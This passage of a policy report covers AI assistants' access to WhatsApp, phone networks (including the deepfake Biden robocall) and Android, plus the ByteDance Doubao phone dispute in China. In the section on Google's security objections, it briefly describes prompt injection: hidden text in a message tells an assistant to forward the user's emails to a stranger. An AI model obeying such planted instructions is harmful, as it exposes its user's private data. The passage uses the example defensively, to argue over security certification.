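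A fee is not necessarily an abuse. The Android Auto judgment allows appropriate payment, and running a messaging network costs money. But it is hard to decide what price is appropriate, a question that also arises when banks charge for access to customer data. The Commission avoided that question for now by restoring the old terms, under which access was free. It could still conclude in its final decision that a lower fee would be lawful.

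### Meta's arguments and the Commission's answers

Meta argued that rival assistants put technical pressure on its systems. The Commission rejected this as a reason for excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera said that the order doesn't require Meta to build anything, only to return to what it was doing until January.

Her answer does not fully address growth, since ten times as many users would send far more messages than Meta handled in 2025. But Meta could have limited the number of messages per developer, as the transport authorities in Ireland and Norway do, instead of banning one kind of service. Meta's pricing also weakens the argument. If the problem had been the cost of extra traffic, Meta could have charged the assistants for access everywhere. Instead, it charges them only in countries where it believes the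 law requires it to admit them, and excludes them elsewhere.

Meta also argued that assistants have many other ways to reach people, such as app stores, operating systems, devices, websites and partnerships, and that the Commission was wrong to treat the API as a key distribution channel, according to Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*. MLex reports that the Commission rejected the argument that access to WhatsApp was unnecessary.

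This argument is stronger against the finding of urgency than against the finding of refusal. If the Android Auto reasoning applies, the Commission doesn't have to prove that assistants cannot survive without WhatsApp, but it still has to show a risk of irreparable harm. That risk is smaller if people can easily find the same assistants elsewhere. The risk probably differs between companies. ChatGPT has its own app and is widely known, while a start-up may depend on people trying its assistant in an app they already have open.

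Meta's third argument was that the Commission had decided to let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, which Meta called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Ribera replied that the order helps small companies as well as large ones. She said Europe has about 6,700 AI start-ups and that the rules apply regardless of nationality. Half of the companies that complained were American.

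Meta's complaint in June omitted that businesses paid only for template messages and not for ordinary replies, so free replies put the assistants on the same footing as everyone else. That changed on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging all businesses for service messages again, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). The assistants are still exempt in the EEA, so a small hotel there may now pay to answer a guest's question, while OpenAI could send replies through ChatGPT for free.

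Meta created this difference by raising the price for other businesses after the order. Even so, its objection is now stronger, and a general charge is harder to describe as an attempt to exclude rivals. Meta's May offer of free messages up to a limit would have dealt with part of the problem by making the largest assistants pay. It would also have charged start-ups once they became popular, just as they began to compete seriously with Meta AI.

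### Italy, Brazil and Türkiye

Italy's competition authority acted before the Commission. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on 25 November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms. It then imposed interim measures, which Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes. Meta called the Italian order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, but it let rival assistants serve Italian users and charged for their messages from 16 February 2026.

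The Italian case showed the Commission that if it only required Meta to lift the ban, Meta could comply and then set a price that few rivals could afford. The Commission had left Italy out of its investigation because of the national case. According to the Commission, it added Italy in April, in cooperation with the Italian authority, so that its findings would cover the whole EEA.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, suspended the ban in January 2026 and set daily fines of R$250,000. It found early evidence that WhatsApp, which has more than 150 million users in Brazil, was dominant in messaging. Meta soon had the order overturned and told developers to stop serving Brazilian users, according to ContentGrip's *Meta starts charging for WhatsApp AI bots in Italy*. By 11 March, Meta was admitting the assistants again for a fee, and it listed Brazil among the countries where the law required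 it to admit them.

Meta decides which rules apply by looking at the country code of the user's phone number. On 15 October 2026 its policy was as follows:

| User's phone number | May rival assistants reply? | Fee for replies |
|---|---|---|
| EEA country, including Italy | Yes | None since 13 May |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes, since 11 March |
| Türkiye | Yes, from 15 October | None |
| Any other country | No | Not applicable |

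A user with a French number can chat with a rival assistant on WhatsApp while a user with a British number cannot, even though both have the same app and the assistant's developer uses the same API. To serve users in many countries, a developer depends on a separate legal requirement in each market.

### Compliance and appeal

Meta's pricing policy suggests it has complied with the main part of the EU order. In the policy, Meta lists every EEA country as open to AI providers and says it has not charged for their replies since 13 May. The free month was still running when the Commission issued its order, so Meta did not resume charging in between. In July, Steptoe wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. The policy is Meta's own account and does not show how quickly Meta approves developers or whether they face other obstacles.

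The policy also doesn't name any assistants that have returned. Poke's developer said it was "very happy" with the order, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity can offer their assistants again, but they would have to win back users who may have moved to other apps since January, and invest in a service that may last only until the Commission's final decision.

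Meta said in June that it would appeal. An appeal to the EU's General Court does not automatically suspend an order, so Meta must keep access free unless a court suspends or overturns the order. If Meta wins, it could bring back the fee or the ban, because its terms still exclude rival assistants wherever the law doesn't require it to admit them.

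## The telephone network: caller authentication and artificial voices

Meta set its own terms for AI assistants on WhatsApp, but US law sets conditions for AI agents that make phone calls. Carriers must sign calls to show what they know about the caller, and callers generally need consent before using an artificial voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, enforces both rules. Most carriers have had to sign calls since 2021, so there are several years of evidence on whether signatures reduce abuse of the telephone network, which is not yet true for the web.

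### How carriers sign a call

Callers can easily fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone, a practice known as spoofing. Some spoofing is lawful, such as when a business shows its main number instead of the number of the line it is calling from, but fraudsters spoof numbers to pose as someone the recipient trusts.

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that lets a carrier vouch for the caller's number. Under the TRACED Act of 2019, carriers had to adopt it on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, with some exemptions. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how it works:

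1. The caller's carrier creates a token, a short record that includes the caller's number and an attestation level: A, B or C.
2. The carrier signs the token and attaches it to the call, with the address of the public key that others need to check the signature.
3. The token travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The receiving carrier fetches the key and checks the signature.
5. The receiving carrier can use the result, along with other information about the call, to decide whether to connect it, label it as spam or block it.

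The main part of a token looks like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "attest": "A",
  "orig": {"tn": "12125550142"},
  "dest": {"tn": ["16035550177"]},
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "origid": "3f0c..."
}
```

It contains the attestation level, the calling and called numbers, the time, and a code that helps the carrier work out where the call came from.

| Level | What the carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
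| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad, or cannot meet the tests for A or B |

The levels do not cover the purpose of the call or whether the voice is human. A fraudster calling from his own number can properly receive an A, and so can an AI agent. When an agent's web requests are signed, its developer does the signing, but on the telephone network the carrier vouches for a customer who pays it to carry calls.

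Carriers need permission to sign. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, decides which carriers qualify and can withdraw a carrier's permission.

### Consent to an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that this includes AI-generated voices. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that calls using these voices are still legal if the caller follows the Act's restrictions, although the FCC (2024) announced in a press release that it had made such voices in robocalls illegal.

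The TCPA restricts artificial-voice calls mainly by requiring consent. According to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), a caller needs the "prior express consent" of the person called before using an artificial voice on a home line, unless an exception applies. The Act also places restrictions on such calls to mobile phones and emergency lines. For telemarketing, consent must be written, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The restrictions apply even if a live person controls the artificial voice during the call.

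Suppose the user in the train errand lived in Boston, and her agent called Sam's mobile in a synthetic voice instead of messaging him. Under the FCC's ruling, the agent would need Sam's consent, not just hers. She could argue that Sam consented by giving her his number, though he probably expected to hear her own voice. If the agent called a restaurant's landline to book a table, these restrictions would usually not apply.

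The FCC's ruling has carried less weight in court since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. The Court held, six to three, that federal trial courts do not have to accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA in civil enforcement cases. They must interpret the Act themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to National Law Review's *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders* (2025). Seven federal appeals courts had previously required trial courts to follow the FCC, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025).

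A company sued over AI calls can now argue that its voices are not "artificial" under the Act. That argument looks weak, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The rule that telemarketers need written consent is easier to challenge, since the Act requires only "prior express consent". Courts could disagree on both questions, so a developer whose agent calls people across the country has good reason to keep getting written consent.

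### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls that used a fake version of President Biden's voice to encourage them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted that he wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone Biden's voice, chose the number and had a company transmit the calls, according to Perkins Coie. The recording cost him $150, according to a statement the FCC (2024) published with its case against the carrier.

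The calls went through Life Corporation to the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo gave 3,978 of them an A-level attestation, according to its settlement with the FCC, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). Lingo had not assigned the number to Life, but its policy allowed an A if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their links to the numbers they used. Lingo relied on Life's certification, its earlier checks on Life, and 16 years of Life's calling patterns. It took no other steps to find out whether the caller was allowed to use the number.

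B would have been a more accurate level, because Lingo knew Life but had not verified the number. The FCC (2024) said the A level made other carriers less likely to block or flag the calls. Carriers also deliver many B-level calls, so it is unclear how many of these calls they would have blocked at level B.

Several proceedings followed:

| Party | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo | FCC case over the A-level signatures | Agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, half the proposed fine |
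| Kramer | FCC case over the spoofed number | $6 million fine in September 2024, which he refuses to pay |
| Kramer | State criminal trial | Acquitted on all charges in June 2025 |
| Life and Voice Broadcasting Corporation | Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Settled by a consent judgment in May 2025 |
| Kramer | The same civil suit | Default judgment of $22,500 in November 2025, which he refuses to pay |

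Kramer told Insurance Journal that the civil suit was a publicity stunt and that he had not responded to it because a jury had already acquitted him. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) covers the criminal trial.

The case provides little evidence of how well the rule on artificial voices works. The FCC issued its ruling 18 days after the calls and fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act (*In the Matter of Steve Kramer*, 2024). It accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the TCPA, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). The voters did sue under the TCPA, along with the Voting Rights Act and state election law, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025).

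For AI agents, the more important part of the case against Kramer may be how the FCC decided who made the calls. Kramer did not physically place the calls, but the FCC found him "so involved in placing the call" that he had initiated it. If a user asks an agent to call 500 people and the developer's software writes the words and picks the times, a regulator could apply that test to the user, the developer or both. Courts disagreed on a similar question in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

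### Attestation levels on unwanted calls

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures on calls received by hundreds of carriers that use its products. The first two columns below come from its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of how signed robocalls divide among the levels.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Estimated share of signed robocalls |
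|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

The levels give receiving carriers some useful information, since a C-level call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But A-level calls are so common that they still account for about two in five signed robocalls, so a carrier that trusted every A-level call would let through many unwanted calls.

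The carriers that send the highest proportions of robocalls also use A-level attestation heavily. Among the ten worst carriers in August, 71% of signed calls had it. In July, almost all signed calls from the ten worst did, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026).

The FCC collected similar evidence from companies and trade groups. Numeracle, which works on caller identity, reported in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A-level attestation. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A- or B-level attestation.

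Some of these signatures must be wrong, because carriers have given an A to calls from invalid numbers, to which no customer can have a verified link. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call analytics, found that in the first half of 2025 certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and smaller carriers to 57%. Other A-level robocalls may be signed correctly, because a robocaller can rent real numbers and let its carrier check them.

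These figures show that requiring carriers to sign calls has not been enough to deter robocallers or the carriers that serve them. Numeracle blames the way carriers are paid, since the carrier that checks the caller earns more when it sends more calls.

Robocall volume rose nearly 12% in the first four months of 2025 compared with 2024, according to *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (Linask, 2025). Informal complaints to the FCC fell significantly over its latest reporting period, 2020 to 2024, according to *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* (In Compliance Magazine). Neither trend shows how many robocalls there would be without call signing, and people may complain less simply because they have stopped answering calls from unknown numbers.

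Nearly half of calls also arrive unsigned. TransNexus counted 54.8% as signed in August 2026, up from 42.3% in April (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026*, 2026). The gap is mostly among smaller carriers. In 2025, carriers signed 85% of traffic between the largest carriers but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones (TNS, 2026). Older equipment that does not use internet technology also hinders signing, as many companies told the FCC (TransNexus, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*).

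Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell products to fix the problem, and the companies don't all count the same kinds of calls. None of these figures separates AI voices from ordinary recordings, so they can't show whether signing deters AI callers in particular.

### Tracing calls after the fact

Signatures may still be useful if they help investigators find callers afterwards. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade body USTelecom, traces suspicious calls back from carrier to carrier. A valid signature identifies the carrier that signed the call, so investigators can go to that carrier first. Even an incorrect A-level attestation can help, because it shows which carrier vouched for the caller.

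The New Hampshire calls were traced quickly. The traceback group answered an FCC subpoena within ten days of the calls, and the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter six days later. Lingo identified Life as its customer. The FCC credits the traceback group and Lingo's cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the signatures contributed.

Tracing should also be manageable because a few carriers seem to account for most illegal calls. ZipDX, a telecoms company, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Almost 11,000 carriers were registered with the FCC in April 2026.

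Acting on what investigators find is harder. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting calls from SK Teleco even after repeated tracebacks linked it to scams. According to the FCC, the Governance Authority has never, on its own initiative, permanently withdrawn a carrier's permission to sign calls, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has done so after FCC enforcement, and its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) says FCC orders led it to remove and add many carriers in 2025.

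The penalties in the New Hampshire case also had uneven effects. Lingo, an established business that needs the regulator's goodwill, agreed to a fine and stricter checks. It may now give an A-level attestation only to calls from numbers it assigned itself, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*. Investigators also identified Kramer, but he has refused to pay his fine.

### Newer rules and proposals

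Later in 2024 the FCC proposed a definition of AI-generated calls, along with rules to make them more transparent. It also asked how to protect beneficial uses of AI on the phone.

The FCC's other recent measures apply to both AI agents and human callers. A rule published in August 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) lets a carrier hire another company to sign its calls, but only with the carrier's own certificate. This makes it harder for a carrier to hide its identity by using another company's name. In April 2026, the FCC asked for views on how carriers should check and record their customers' identities.

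The FCC went further in May 2026, when it proposed that:

- carriers could verify a customer's link to a number only by approved methods, such as having assigned the number themselves;
- carriers would check the owners, finances and legal record of any carrier that sends them calls;
- the Governance Authority would investigate suspect carriers without waiting for a formal complaint, and report to the FCC every quarter.

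Under these proposals, Lingo could not have relied on Life's assurance to give the calls an A-level attestation. A developer that wants an A for its agent's calls would probably have to identify itself to a carrier and either get its numbers from that carrier or prove its right to use numbers from elsewhere. That should be easy for a large company but could be a burden for a small developer whose agent makes a few calls a week.

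Stricter levels could also hurt legitimate callers who use an intermediary. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people through video interpreters, told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C and that carriers might then block them or label them as spam. An AI agent that speaks for someone who cannot use a phone could face the same problem if its carrier doesn't know who the user is.

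## Phone operating systems: the EU's Android order and China's Doubao phone

The company that controls a smartphone's operating system decides whether an AI assistant may listen for a voice command, read the screen or press buttons in other apps. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. In China, the phone maker ZTE had already given Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, deep access to the operating system, but WeChat, Alipay and other apps restricted the assistant within days.

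### What an assistant needs from a phone

Suppose the user in the train errand lives in Brussels and gives her instructions aloud while cooking. To buy the ticket and message Sam, her assistant needs four kinds of access. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) describes them and the parts of Android that Google has reserved for its own services.

| Kind of access | What the assistant needs | What Google reserved |
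|---|---|---|
| Invocation | To hear its wake word while the screen is off | The chip that listens for "Hey Google" |
| Context | To see the screen and find her travel plans in other apps | AppSearch, which searches the data that apps store on the phone |
| Actions | To buy the ticket in one app and write to Sam in another | App Functions and Computer Control, two tools for operating other apps |
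| Resources | To keep working in the background and run AI models on the phone | AICore, the system service that hosts Google's on-device model |

Google can reserve these features because Android keeps each app in a sandbox, where it cannot see into other apps or operate them. An app can reach outside its sandbox only through openings that the operating system provides. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), which sets out Google's security case, says that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all run in sandboxes on Android. Unless the phone's maker has given it extra access, such an assistant can tell the user about trains but cannot open the ticket seller's app and buy a ticket.

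Notebookcheck reports that Android's chief, Sameer Samat, pointed out after the decision that users can choose another default assistant in Android's settings. But Android allows only one default assistant at a time, and access to AppSearch comes with that role, so users would have to replace Gemini to let a rival see the same data. Even then, Scott Morton writes, the tools for operating other apps would work only with Gemini. Most people also carry just one phone, so they cannot easily use a second operating system for a different assistant.

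### The order under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, sets rules in advance for gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission has designated because other companies need them to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies effective interoperability, free of charge, with the operating system features that its own services use. If Gemini can use an Android feature, a rival assistant must be able to use it equally well.

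The Commission does not have to prove that the company abused a dominant position, as it does in the WhatsApp case. Scott Morton prefers this approach because EU and US authorities spent more than a decade on competition cases over Google's search engine, largely without success.

The Commission spelled out what Google must do through a specification procedure, which it opened on 27 January 2026. It published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the final ones on 16 July. The measures bind Google, but the Commission cannot impose fines in this procedure, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It would have to open a separate investigation to fine Google for disobeying. Google can challenge the decision in court.

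The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open:

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Appear over the current screen and use what is on it | No |
| Wake word | Respond to its own wake word at any time | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
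| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions before the user asks | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
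| Google's on-device models | Use them on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Other on-device models | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) says instead that 12 of the 13 features in the April draft survived. The draft listed proactive suggestions and integration with Google's own services as separate features. The Commission's final list puts proactive suggestions under context-aware intelligence, and access to Google apps such as Gmail and Maps under structured integration. Wolters Kluwer reaches 12 because it still counts integration with Google's services separately, so 11 is the better figure.

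Google may not charge for any of this access or reserve it for the default assistant. It must open the features on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, publish full documentation and let developers test their assistants in advance. If it adds a function to one of the 11 features for Gemini, it must give rivals that function at the same time. Phone makers do not have to add hardware, so a wake word will work with the screen off only on phones that already have the necessary chip.

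Google must open the features by the release of Android 18, or by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The user in Brussels could then ask one assistant about trains and another about recipes without changing any settings.

### Certification for five features

Google may require assistants to meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity before they can use the five features marked "yes" in the table. Integrity here means that an assistant does not interfere with the proper working of the system. Google's conditions must be objective and treat developers equally, and it may not add commercial ones. The Commission justifies this exception on the grounds that it considers the features sensitive.

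The timetable leaves developers some time to prepare:

1. By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms for developers and the Commission to comment on.
2. By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications.
3. Each applicant gets a decision within four weeks, so a developer that applies on the first day should have one by 29 May.
4. A certified assistant can use the restricted features once Google has opened them.

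Google can certify an assistant itself, or the developer can go to an independent certifier that Google has approved. Wolters Kluwer cites criteria of three kinds from the decision:

- Ability: the assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that allow it to interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously.
- Security: it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".
- The developer's reputation: the developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for testing how well its assistant resists attack.

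The ability criterion could exclude a simple assistant that does one job safely. Services that are not AI assistants can apply for the restricted features through a separate process, but the Commission gives few details.

Google can revoke certification, or suspend an assistant temporarily if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision does not specify how strong this evidence must be. It adds that Google's existing tool for disabling harmful apps, Play Protect, has wrongly flagged apps before. A small developer could lose many of its users after even a short suspension, since they would still have Gemini on their phones.

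A developer that Google refuses can appeal, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeal. In the meantime, the developer can offer an assistant that uses the six unrestricted features. This assistant would hear the user and see her screen but could not operate the ticket seller's app. The developer can also complain to the Commission, which will monitor Google's work particularly closely for two years. A complaint might lead the Commission to examine Google's criteria, but would not by itself get the assistant certified.

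Kleidermacher and Liderman say that Google must also let users bypass certification and grant features such as screen automation to any app. The Commission's explanation of the decision does not mention a bypass. If the bypass works as Google describes, a developer refused certification could still reach users willing to use it.

### Changes since the April draft

| | April draft | July decision |
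|---|---|---|
| Features listed | 13 | 11 |
| Certification | None | Allowed for five features |
| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 for many features | 1 August 2027 |
| Access to the wake-word system | Through an API | Google can choose the method |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | Public version of the final report on each feature, and of others only if the Commission asks |

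The change to APIs will make the order harder to enforce. An outsider can call a documented API and compare the result with what Google promised. If Google only has to provide an ability, and can choose how, the Commission has to test whether a rival's assistant performs as well as Gemini.

The draft had a similar weakness on Android's wake words, because it described the technical parts but set no figures for speed or delay. The Commission had set such figures in an earlier order on Apple's Wi-Fi features, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*. Without them for Android, the maker of a rival assistant that responds half a second later than Gemini might have trouble proving that Google has broken the rules.

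With fewer public reports, competitors will also be less able to spot problems and alert the Commission. Wolters Kluwer considers such complaints a cheaper form of supervision than inspections by the Commission's own staff. Google's plans could contain trade secrets, but under the draft, only versions with confidential material removed would have been published.

### Google's security objections

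Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android security at Google, describe prompt injection, among other risks. In this attack, someone hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a message to the user in Brussels might contain hidden text telling her assistant to forward her emails to a stranger. A sandboxed assistant that follows the instruction can do limited damage, but one with screen automation could open her email app and forward them.

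They argue that Google should have the final say on approving, suspending and revoking assistants, with outside laboratories only advising it. Google sees attacks across many phones and can respond faster than a laboratory that tests an assistant once. But Google would be judging competitors of Gemini, and the July decision already gives it considerable control by letting it approve the certifiers. Google omits this when it claims that outside certification would happen "without any oversight".

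The objection to ambient data is more convincing. Google may require certification before an assistant uses the screen to make suggestions, but not before it receives a live feed of the screen and microphone. Kleidermacher and Liderman say this lets any unvetted app record continuously and secretly. The European Commission says rivals must meet the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google, so the recording should not be secret. But people may consent without understanding how much an app will hear.

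Twelve security specialists signed the article. Several work for testing laboratories, which gives them relevant expertise but also a possible commercial interest in more certification. They asked the Commission to consult security experts while Google implements the measures.

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely and that phone makers play a key part in vetting them. That arrangement works for developers that have a deal with a phone maker. The order is meant to help start-ups that have no such deal and rely on users to download their apps.

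Apple sided with Google during the consultation. It criticized the draft for requiring "open and unfettered access", according to MacRumors' *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (2026). In its submission, Apple (2026) also warned that voice activation could record people by accident. Apple has its own dispute with the Commission over the DMA. It has kept its new Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU, and the Commission has rejected its proposal to give rivals access through a secured interface, Notebookcheck reports. The July order covers only Android, so it doesn't help rival assistants on iPhones.

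### Whether Google regains its discretion

Critics of the certification regime say it gives Google back much of the control the order was supposed to remove. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five restricted features are close to the ones a rival needs most, because they let it understand the user's situation and act in other apps. Wolters Kluwer also doubts that anyone can objectively check a standard such as "adequately hardened".

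The regime is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 order on how Apple's iPhones connect to other companies' devices. In that order, the Commission said that a gatekeeper may not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that lawmakers had considered security and data protection as reasons to limit access but accepted only the integrity of the system. A gatekeeper could not refuse a company access simply because it distrusted that company.

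According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. That distinction would be reasonable, since an agent with screen automation might open a banking app, which a faulty pair of headphones cannot do. The Commission also has no settled test to adopt. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standards body ETSI published its basic security standard for AI only in December 2025, and that the standard does not yet deal with the particular risks of agents. Someone therefore has to judge each assistant, but it need not be a company that has its own.

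As an alternative, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposes opening ordinary app-level access to everyone and, for deeper access, requiring certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Developers would then have to meet a public standard instead of one that Google writes. A general product standard might miss weaknesses specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection.

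Separately, from September 2026, Google will require developers of all Android apps to register with it before they can distribute apps to certified Android devices, even outside Google's own app store. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may use and change, argues in its *DMA* (2026) that access under the Android order should not depend on this registration. Otherwise, a developer could qualify for the restricted features but be unable to reach users because of a registration dispute.

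FSFE's *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle is Over Who Controls* (2026) compares Google's position with that of the Bell System, the former US telephone monopoly, which said other companies' equipment would damage its network. In the Carterfone case of 1968, the US telecoms regulator let customers connect their own devices as long as the devices didn't harm the network. The comparison supports opening Android but doesn't rule out certification, since someone still had to determine which devices were harmless.

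### How the Doubao phone worked

The Doubao phone, officially the Nubia M153, went on sale in China on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495), according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. ZTE and ByteDance released it as a limited technology preview, and it sold out immediately. Users could ask the built-in assistant to compare prices in several shopping apps or book a restaurant.

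*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) explains how the assistant operated apps that had never agreed to work with it. When a task required planning, the phone sent an image of each screen to ByteDance's servers, an AI model there selected a tap or swipe, and the assistant performed it. Perplexity's Comet uses much the same cycle.

Comet works inside a browser, but Doubao could work across the phone's apps because ZTE gave it INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission to send taps and keystrokes to other apps. Downloaded apps cannot normally get this permission. ByteDance needed only ZTE's agreement because China blocks Google's services and each phone maker adds its own software to the open-source version of Android.

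### Why the apps refused it

On 3 December, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when Doubao tried to operate it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. Restrictions then spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game *Honor of Kings*, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

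Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking direct action against the phone and said the phone had triggered existing security controls. This is plausible, because fraud-detection software may react to simulated taps regardless of their source. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) also attributes the warnings and logouts to the way Doubao imitated a person. But Tencent could have adjusted its controls to allow the assistant, and initially did not.

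Banks said they could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, so a hijacked assistant could make payments that looked genuine. Users also worried about privacy. In a widely shared video, a user found that the bank balance on the phone also appeared on other devices logged in to Doubao. Friends whose messages appeared on the screen had not agreed to share anything with ByteDance.

ByteDance said it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent. An industry expert told the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* that ByteDance did not store the screen images on its servers or train its models on them. That would address part of the privacy problem but would not help a bank recognize a fraudulent payment.

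The app companies also stood to lose money. Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist, warned in SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* that agents reduce the time people spend in apps and so cut advertising revenue. ByteDance also might have steered customers to its own shopping service, Douyin. The commercial motive is more persuasive for Taobao than for the banks, which have less advertising to lose and more reason to fear fraud.

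ByteDance soon made concessions. On 6 December it said it would stop the assistant from claiming rewards that apps offer to human users, according to Tech Edition (2025). It also limited the assistant's use in financial apps and games. The phone's operating system still gave Doubao the same permission, but by then the assistant could do much less with it.

### Agreements with the apps

Chinese companies have since moved towards access that app owners have approved. In June 2026 Tencent agreed to let WeChat accept commands from phone makers' AI assistants, including those of Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026). Honor was first, and half of its phones in active use already supported the feature, sources told Caixin (*多家手机厂商与微信合作落地AI智能体 荣耀首批接入*, 2026).

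With this feature, an Honor user can ask the phone's assistant, YOYO, to call or message a particular friend. YOYO passes the instruction to WeChat to carry out, so YOYO doesn't have to read the screen or imitate taps. The agreement covers calls, messages and finding contacts, but not WeChat's other functions, according to UDN's *騰訊攜手機業升級AI功能 外界推測為自研智慧助理鋪路*. An earlier version of the feature ended because phone makers refused to share users' raw voice recordings and voiceprints with WeChat. A person familiar with the talks said WeChat had now compromised.

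Tencent may have its own reasons for opening WeChat this far. UDN reports that the company is planning an assistant that would use WeChat's payments and mini-programs, the small apps inside WeChat. Tencent can now set the terms for other assistants' use of WeChat and keep the more valuable functions for its own assistant.

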